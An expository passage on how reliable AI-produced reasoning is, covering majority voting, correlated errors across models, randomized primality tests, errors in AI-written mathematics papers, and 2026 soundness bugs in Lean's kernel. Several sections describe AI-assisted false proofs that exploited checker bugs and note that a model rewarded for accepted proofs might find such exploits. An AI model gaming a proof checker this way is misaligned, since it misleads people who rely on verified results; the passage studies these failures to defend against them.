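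The calculation treats every step as equally hard, which was nearly true. In a trial, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times, though this result is still compatible with about 300 double errors in a million steps. In the full run, a few steps were unusually hard, and one needed 18 votes. In some samples for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top of its pile when the top was disk 2, and made an illegal move. The correct answer still won the vote. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, against about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding replies that broke the length or format rules reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

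Optimal algorithms for the puzzle exist, so a program of a few lines can produce the same million moves in about a second, as Meyerson and colleagues in effect concede. They were testing whether a model can carry out a long plan, which they supplied. They also defined the steps in advance, each step had exactly one right answer, and a short description of the position contained all the information needed for the next call. A treatment plan has none of these properties. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the votes would still have selected the moves it prescribed, even if the voting worked as intended at all million steps.

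Meyerson and colleagues also began work on tasks where the model has to find the steps itself. Their system split multiplications into smaller problems and voted on the splits as well as the answers. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied all the pairs of 5-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of the pairs of 6-digit numbers.

### Mistakes that different models share

Asking a second language model can fail to expose the first one's error, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set of questions, most of them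 with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture, which weakens the hope that voting will get easier as models improve. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the link with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and this happens more often with better models.

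Suppose a clinic accepts an answer only if two models agree on it. When both models are wrong, the clinic would still accept a wrong answer about 60% of the time if the models behaved as they did on the four-option questions. The study doesn't show how often both models would be wrong, and it compares different models, not repeated samples from one. Even so, it shows that multiplying two models' error rates is not a valid way to estimate how often they will give the same wrong answer. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time may give the same wrong answer more than once in 10,000 questions. A model that grades another model's work can also share its mistakes.

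### Algorithms with a known chance of error

Chance by itself does not make a method unreliable. Software that generates encryption keys needs very large prime numbers, and it usually finds them with a randomised algorithm, the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number $N$, the algorithm writes $N - 1$ as $2^s d$ with $d$ odd and picks a random base $a$ between 1 and $N - 1$. It then works out the remainders of

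$$a^d,\ a^{2d},\ a^{4d},\ \dots,\ a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

on division by $N$. If $N$ is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is $N - 1$. If neither happens, $N$ is certainly composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers.

For $N$ = 25, $N$ − 1 = 24 = 2³ × 3, so the test uses the remainders of $a^3$, $a^6$ and $a^{12}$ on division by 25. For base 2 these are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 is composite. For base 7 the first two are 18 and 24, and 25 passes as if it were prime. Four of the 24 possible bases (1, 7, 18 and 24) give this false result.

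Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at most a quarter of the possible bases let an odd composite number pass the Miller–Rabin primality test. After $k$ rounds with independent random bases, such a number passes with probability at most $4^{-k}$, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 rounds. By the previous section's rough estimate for faulty chips, a randomly chosen processor has about a one in four trillion chance of a silent error in any given millisecond. If the test takes a millisecond, then beyond about 21 rounds a silent hardware error is more likely than a composite number passing by chance.

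The bound holds for every composite number, even one chosen by an attacker, because the algorithm picks its bases at random and the attacker can't predict them. It no longer holds if a programmer fixes the bases in advance. In 1995, François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime base below 307.

A language model also makes random draws, but nobody has proved that for every prompt at least some fixed share of them gives the right answer. For some prompts the share may be close to zero, and then a thousand samples will repeat the mistake. The chance in a benchmark's error rate comes from the choice of test questions, so the rate guarantees nothing when a user looks for prompts that fail. A bound like Rabin's would also need an exact definition of a right answer for every prompt, which exists for primality but not for most of what people ask chatbots.

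Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out how to turn an average error rate into a bound for each input in some kinds of arithmetic. To multiply 15 by 20 with an unreliable multiplier, one can draw a random number, say 613, use the multiplier to compute 15 × 633 and 15 × 613, and subtract the second result from the first, which gives 9,495 − 9,195 = 300. If the numbers wrap round at some fixed limit, each of the two multiplications is equally likely to be any in the range, regardless of the original problem. A multiplier that is wrong on 1% of the range then gives a wrong difference at most 2% of the time for every input, and repeating the process and taking a majority vote can make this error rate as small as needed. The method relies on the simple algebraic structure of multiplication, and there is no known way to convert a question about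 a patient's antibiotics into a random question with a related answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether passing 40 rounds of a randomized primality test deserves the same standing as a proof that a number is prime. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such tests as a way of establishing truths. They already accept long proofs with gaps and a real chance of error, and a primality test can be far more reliable. Kenny Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), replied that a proof should be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by reading it. A reader given a list of 40 bases can't tell whether the author drew them at random or picked the ones that work, and has to trust the author. This objection also applies to a vote among a model's samples, which has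 no bound on its chance of error, but not to a Lean proof that a model found by luck, since anyone can rerun the checker.

### One sign error and three papers

Errors in published AI mathematics give some idea of the mistakes models make outside tests. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal model, and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an update to an old citation, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

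About 45% of the release came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That figure doesn't show how well the code matches the papers. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal version might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). A proof checker catches slips such as sign errors, which a tired reader can miss.

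After one day, people had found fatal flaws in three of the 722 manuscripts, so 0.4% is only a lower limit on the share that had one. Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, and a sign error deep in a long calculation can go unnoticed for years. Counting the 14 revisions as well brings the figure to 2.4%, but some of those revisions changed only wording or references.

The figure also doesn't describe the model's reasoning in general. OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, which left out most failures. The papers with complete Lean proofs are a favourable selection too, since a false theorem can't have one, so any remaining false results must be among the other papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but it gives no error rate.

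A method biologists use to count animals can give a better estimate of the number of errors. Suppose two reviewers read the same papers independently, and one finds ten errors, the other eight, with four in common. The second reviewer has found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If eight is also 40% of all the errors, there are about 20, of which the reviewers have found 14 between them. If both tend to notice the same errors, as two language models probably would, the true number is higher. Another method is to pick 100 of the unformalized papers at random and work on each until it has a Lean proof or a confirmed error. If all 100 are correct, one can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the rest are wrong.

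The case shows how errors spread from paper to paper. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, so they were not independent failures, but the damage was greater than a count of one mistake would suggest. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 98% chance of being sound, an invented figure, the chance that all three were sound would be about 94%. This is the formula $p^n$ again, with papers in place of steps. A complete Lean proof of one of the papers would remove that paper's share of the risk.

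### Errors in papers by people

Human mathematicians make such errors too, and Google DeepMind has begun to look for them on a large scale. In early December 2026 it released many papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean, most of them recent preprints in mathematics and computer science. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the total at about 28,000 papers and says that 1,109 of the records, about 4%, are marked as having a key claim that the formal version refuted.

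The 4% figure is not an error rate for human mathematicians. According to the project's documentation, a mismatch doesn't mean the paper is wrong. A claim can come out false because the model left out a condition that every reader in the field takes for granted, or because it misunderstood a definition. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that Lean has checked the code but people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers. Software agents had reviewed the records, and many of the papers' authors had not yet heard from the project.

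A comparison with OpenAI's 0.4% would therefore be misleading. OpenAI confirmed its three failures, but they came to light in a single day, whereas the 1,109 marks came from a systematic search and no person has checked most of them yet. A fair comparison of people and models would require running the same search on both sets of papers and having experts examine every mark.

One author, Zeilberger (2026), has already confirmed that the project found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in a 2018 paper, along with an easy repair. The lemma was true. Zeilberger called the mistake obvious in hindsight and thought the referees had probably missed it because they believed the lemma and read the passage a little too quickly.

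## What a proof checker guarantees

Unlike the referees of Zeilberger's paper, Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step of a proof, no matter how plausible the result seems. But the kernel is a program, and in the summer of 2026 people working with AI found several ways to make it accept false theorems.

### From commands to a proof expression

At one dose every six hours, a patient can have four doses of intravenous acetaminophen a day. The theorem `dose_le_limit` caps each dose at 1,000 mg, so a day's doses can't exceed 4,000 mg. Three tactics are enough to prove this in Lean:

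```lean
theorem daily_limit (kg : Nat) :
    4 * dose kg ≤ 4000 := by
  show 4 * dose kg ≤ 4 * 1000
  apply Nat.mul_le_mul_left
  exact dose_le_limit kg
```

After the word `by`, Lean displays a goal, which is what the user still has to prove. The `show` tactic restates the goal with 4 × 1,000 in place of 4,000. The `apply` tactic brings in a library lemma: if *m* ≤ *n*, then *k* × *m* ≤ *k* × *n* for any multiplier *k*. This leaves a smaller goal, `dose kg ≤ 1000`, and `exact` closes it with the earlier theorem. While the tactics run, a part of Lean called the elaborator builds a proof expression and fills in details that the user left out. Apart from some bookkeeping, the result is this:

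```lean
fun kg => Nat.mul_le_mul_left 4 (dose_le_limit kg)
```

The kernel receives the expression and the claim, but not the tactics. It works out the type of the expression from the inside outwards:

1. The kernel has already accepted `dose_le_limit` for every weight. Applied to `kg`, it has the type `dose kg ≤ 1000`.
2. The lemma takes a multiplier and a proof that one number is at most another. Given 4 and the proof from step 1, it has the type `4 * dose kg ≤ 4 * 1000`.
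3. The claim contains 4,000 where this type contains 4 × 1,000. The kernel does the multiplication, and the two match.
4. The opening `fun kg =>` makes the whole expression a function that turns any weight into a proof for that weight. In Lean, such a function is a proof of the statement for all weights.

### Axioms and missing proofs

Step 1 relied on an earlier theorem, which relied on a lemma from the library. Such references eventually lead back to definitions and to axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes objects equal once a user has grouped them as equivalent, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any type known to have one, without specifying which.

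A user can also declare new axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Another gap is the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It lets people on large projects work on later parts before finishing earlier ones, but Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` with only a warning. The command `#print axioms` reveals both problems by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx` for a missing proof.

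### Proofs from untrusted authors

The kernel checks the finished expression, so nobody needs to trust the elaborator or the person or model that wrote the proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the elaborator as untrusted by design.

A Lean proof file can still be dangerous because it can include programs that run during compilation, before the kernel has checked anything. These programs could in theory delete the user's files, as Xena warns, or alter Lean's memory so that a false theorem seems to have passed. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error in a text-handling function that let a nonsensical proof appear on screen as if it had been checked. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

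People who receive a proof from a source they don't trust therefore check it in stages:

1. They compile the files in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer.
2. They export the finished proof expressions to a data file, which contains no code that could run.
3. In a fresh process, they run the kernel on the data file, list the axioms, and compare the theorem with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. Lean's tool for this stage is called Comparator.

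### Protected theorems and stored proofs

Lean can export proofs because it keeps the proof expressions. An older family of proof assistants, which includes HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle, discards them. The family descends from LCF, which the computer scientist Robin Milner built in the 1970s.

Milner designed the programming language ML for this purpose. In an LCF-style system, "theorem" is a protected type of data. Any part of the program can store theorems and pass them around, but only functions in the kernel can create them. Each of these functions carries out one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If the second input is anything other than "A", the function returns an error. A tactic can call these functions in any order, but the ML compiler rejects code that tries to create a theorem in another way. A theorem's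 existence therefore shows that the kernel carried out each step, so the system can discard the steps.

Not recording the steps of a proof saves a great deal of memory, but a sceptic who wants to repeat the check has to run the whole development again in the same system, unless somebody has adapted that system to record the steps. The sceptic can check a stored Lean proof with a different checker, written by different people in a different programming language.

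### The trusted base

Several things have to work correctly for an accepted Lean theorem to be true, and each has its own safeguard.

| Component | Possible failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The rules allow a contradiction | A model of the logic in set theory |
| Kernel code | The programmers left out a check | A second checker, or a proof about the checker |
| Compiler, runtime and number library | Correct code runs incorrectly | A checker built with other tools |
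| Hardware | The chip miscalculates silently | A second run on another machine |

For large numbers, Lean's official kernel does even the multiplication in step 3 with an outside library called GMP. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. Faults in a runtime or library can also affect programs that have been proved correct.

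Hardware errors are a smaller worry. A crude estimate is one silent error per 1.2 million hours, so a processor that spends an hour checking a proof has less than a one in a million chance of making a silent error. The error would also have to make the kernel accept a bad proof, whereas most random faults would make it reject a good one or crash.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The logic itself might seem a natural thing to verify in Lean. In 1931, however, Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem. Let $T$ be a formal system that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and let $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ be the statement that $T$ contains no contradiction. Then

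$$\text{if } T \text{ is consistent, } T \text{ does not prove } \mathrm{Con}(T)$$

If someone proved in Lean, without extra assumptions, that Lean's logic is consistent, the proof would show that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Such a proof could not establish consistency anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency.

Logicians have instead built a model of Lean's logic in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The model interprets each type as a set and each proof as an element of that set. A false statement becomes the empty set, so it can't have a proof. Lean's types come in an infinite series of levels, each one an object in the next, and the model needs a very large set for every level. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) don't guarantee that sets this large exist, so the model also assumes inaccessible cardinals, which are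 infinite sizes that the usual ways of building sets can't reach from below. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) summarises Mario Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every *n*.

Benjamin Werner's work gives a result in the other direction. Together, the two results show that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with a version of set theory that has infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, meaning that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction.

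Two equiconsistent systems can prove different theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the larger system then proves something false. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals do prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

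### The bugs of summer 2026

The kernel's code is more likely to cause trouble than the logic. But according to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its entire release history.

AI models have become good at finding bugs. On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so proofs checked through Comparator were safe.

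Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar had produced the file with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid. Lean accepted it because the kernel omitted a check on one complicated kind of data type. The same bug could also allow an invalid proof to pass Comparator.

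The file also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda does make the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but Kumar had used a version about a week old, which had an unrelated bug that the file also exploited. A repaired version was already available. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

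On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. According to de Moura, the developers had a fix ready an hour later. They released it the same day, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used AI to look for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, including the two from July. Only two of the six would have affected a proof that the user had exported and checked with Comparator. A release on 21 August fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel and a fault in Lean's memory management that could also lead to a false proof. On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the whole bug hunt.

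People found these errors by deliberately looking for them. None of the release notes mentions a case where the errors let someone working in good faith prove a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

### How much a second checker adds

After the Collatz affair, Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped create Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for recursive data types, and the bug was in that part of the kernel. Isabelle and the HOL systems offer the same data types, but their developers constructed them from a few basic axioms. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it can't cause a contradiction because it lies outside the kernel. Paulson concedes that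 Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

The Lean developers seem to accept part of this, and have begun to simplify the kernel and the rules it implements. Breitner maintains that the theory behind these data types was always plausible and that the difficulty was in the bookkeeping.

Paulson also criticizes storing proofs so that a second program can check them, which he compares to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and nanoda had failed to catch this one.

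He published this on 30 July, and the evidence soon became more favourable to rechecking. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all six programming mistakes Selsam had found by then. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of the two kernel bugs repaired on 21 August but accepted the false proof based on the other. The memory fault did not affect nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime. Nanoda did not share the Collatz bug either. In total, it shared one of these ten faults in the official kernel or its runtime.

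The benefit of a second checker depends on this overlap:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{A accepts}) \times P(\text{B accepts, given that A does})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers would accept one false proof in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would accept one false proof in 100 million. If the second instead accepts a tenth of the false proofs that get past the first, both accept one in 100,000, so adding the second checker cuts the number of accepted false proofs by a factor of ten rather than 10,000. One in ten is a very rough estimate, since it comes from only ten faults and the researchers were looking mainly for bugs in the official kernel.

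Proof checkers with a common origin can share bugs. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types is ported from that kernel. A flaw in the logic would affect every checker that implements it correctly.

The formula also applies only if false proofs arise by accident. Somebody who wants a false proof accepted can keep searching until one passes both checkers. The checkers don't need to share a bug, because one file can exploit a different bug in each, as Kumar's did. Arnault constructed a composite number that passes a primality test with fixed bases, and a fixed pair of checkers is vulnerable in the same way. The same concern applies to a language model that is rewarded in training for every proof the checkers accept. Frequent updates help by fixing bugs that are already public, but they can't rule out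 a pair of bugs that nobody has reported.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

A stronger remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with a checker called lean4lean. In the 2024 paper, Carneiro reports that lean4lean could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. By the summer of 2026, its consistency proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. According to de Moura, trying to finish that part would have exposed the bug.

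Breitner wanted a faster route, so on 30 July he asked Claude for a version of nanoda with a small LCF-style system inside it. For every step in a Lean proof, the program would also prove a matching fact about sets. If a step simplified one expression to another, for example, the program had to prove that both stood for the same set. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made the program too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

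The project that followed, con-leche, needs only one proof, about the checker as a whole. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one. Con-leche has come with Lean since October 2026. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

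The proof about con-leche rests on several assumptions. One is that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Another is that the official Lean kernel correctly accepted the proof. Relying on that kernel is partly circular, but a bug in it would undermine the result only if the proof happened to depend on that bug. Anyone who doubts this can recheck the proof with nanoda.

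The proof also covers con-leche's source code, not the machine code that runs, so Lean's compiler or runtime could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron doesn't use Lean's compiler or runtime. Such an error could let a false proof pass both checkers only if the Rust tools contained a matching one, which de Moura considers very unlikely. The two checkers share an algorithm, but this is less of a weakness than it was for lean4lean because con-leche's proof covers it.

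### Seventeen million lines

Five weeks after Lean began to ship with con-leche, the checker had an unusually important proof to verify. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers.

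The proof was 17 million lines of uncommented Lean. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Nobody could have refereed the proof in the usual way. Some of the code also skipped the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. Several of the summer's bugs could be reached only by skipping those checks, so it mattered a good deal which kernels accepted the proof.

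By the end of the first day, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had recorded these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axioms behind the main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
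| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | Declined to check |

The shipped versions declined the proof because they didn't support one data type it uses, not because they found an error. The theorem about con-leche covers only the proofs that the checker accepts, and the checker may decline a valid one. According to Maier, con-ron had also accepted the proof by 22 November.

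The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, which gives some idea of the burden Paulson complains about. Exporting the proof also let volunteers around the world check the same file with different programs within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got an identical export, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

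On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels that come with Lean accepted the new proof the next day in a five-hour run. The kernels were nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and two versions of the official kernel.

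If the checkers worked correctly and Lean's logic is consistent, the proof that the kernels accepted shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that Robin's inequality, a limit on the sum of a whole number's divisors, holds for every number above 5,040. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break the limit, and a finite calculation could show it. That calculation would give a Lean proof that the hypothesis is false, which would contradict the accepted proof and make Lean's logic inconsistent.

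The kernels' checks don't show why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has begun a guide for mathematicians, written with three AI models. The 22 November version runs to 265 pages and still takes thirteen steps for granted. A kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one in Mathlib. Experts had already read and approved Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

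## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

A kernel's input contains only the formal statement and nothing about what people meant by it.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes Xena, gives a two-line example of how the two can differ. Apart from the name and the letters, it is this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and `ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`. The code defines `Fermat` as the statement that if *n* is at least 3, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ*. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem, which it resembles, is about positive whole numbers.

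Lean compiles the definition without a warning, because a false statement can still be well-formed. But nobody can prove it, so this mistake would be noticed as soon as someone tried. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof and nothing reveals the mistake.

### True statements that say too little

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the acetaminophen program never returns more than 1,000 mg, and writes the claim as a difference:

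```lean
theorem safe (kg : Nat) : 0 ≤ 1000 - dose kg :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1,000 − 5,000 is 0. The claim that 1,000 minus the dose is at least 0 therefore holds for every possible `dose` program, including one that always returns 5,000 mg. The proof uses only the lemma that every natural number is at least zero. A theorem with an impossible condition is also true regardless of its conclusion. For example, any theorem about "every weight below 0 kg" is true if weights are natural numbers, because no natural number is below 0.

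A file can also change the meaning of familiar notation. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one line makes + stand for multiplication and the next proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is then a valid proof that 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's standard checks at the time accepted the file, and the command that prints a theorem still displayed "1 + 0 = 0". Nobody is likely to write this by accident, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a trick. Comparator guards against it by checking the proved statement against a trusted one.

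### Four questions about a Lean proof

In the post, from 12 November 2026, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Software can answer the last three questions, given a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Answering the first question requires a reader who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

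*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, applies all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have found these overstatements because the web pages were not part of their input. The newest version of Lean also failed to compile two of the files and listed an extra axiom for eight theorems. In one example of the extra axiom, the new version had only replaced one library proof with another, and the theorem meant the same as before. The site has since fixed all these faults.

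OpenAI's October release has the same problem on a larger scale. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but which is not the conjecture. He suspects that OpenAI published while some of the formal versions were incomplete.

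The 13% counts only papers whose main theorem is missing from the code, so it is not an estimate of all mismatches. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the papers diverge from their formal versions "in subtle or significant ways", but they give no number. In the November post, Buzzard said he had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet done them.

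A Lean proof can also cover a paper's most important result and leave out the rest. In papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. OpenAI gives two proofs, and only one of them has a Lean version. The other follows a programme that Morrison helped develop (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). Morrison has started a project to formalize this second proof and jokes that it may be nonsense until that is done.

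### Statements that need thousands of lines

The two-line Fermat statement is easy to check because it involves only whole numbers and powers. Much of modern mathematics concerns objects that take many definitions to describe, and an error in any of them can change the theorem. The Hodge conjecture, for example, concerns the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and Mathlib lacks some of the concepts behind it. A proposed Lean statement of the conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, according to Xena.

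Another of Buzzard's cases is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

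He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The argument has some force, though it sounds circular. If the library defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The argument fails if a faulty definition lets extra groups onto the list, because the statement would then be weaker and Lean would still accept a proof. A definition that every group satisfied would make the theorem trivial. A formal version of an unproved conjecture lacks even this partial support.

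### The dispute over Connes' rigidity conjecture

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a long formal proof. The dispute concerns groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the whole numbers with addition. Mathematicians can construct the group von Neumann algebra *L*(*G*) from any group *G*, but this algebra may keep only part of the information about the group.

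Two groups with the elements 00, 01, 10 and 11 show how the information gets lost. In the first group, addition works digit by digit without carrying, so 01 + 01 = 00. In the second, addition carries, so 01 + 01 = 10. The groups are different, but their algebras are the same, because each algebra consists of four copies of the complex numbers.

In the early 1980s, the mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that two different infinite groups can't have the same algebra if both meet two conditions. Each group must have infinite conjugacy classes, which roughly means that it is very far from commutative, and Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. A pair of different groups with the same algebra refutes the conjecture only if both groups meet both conditions.

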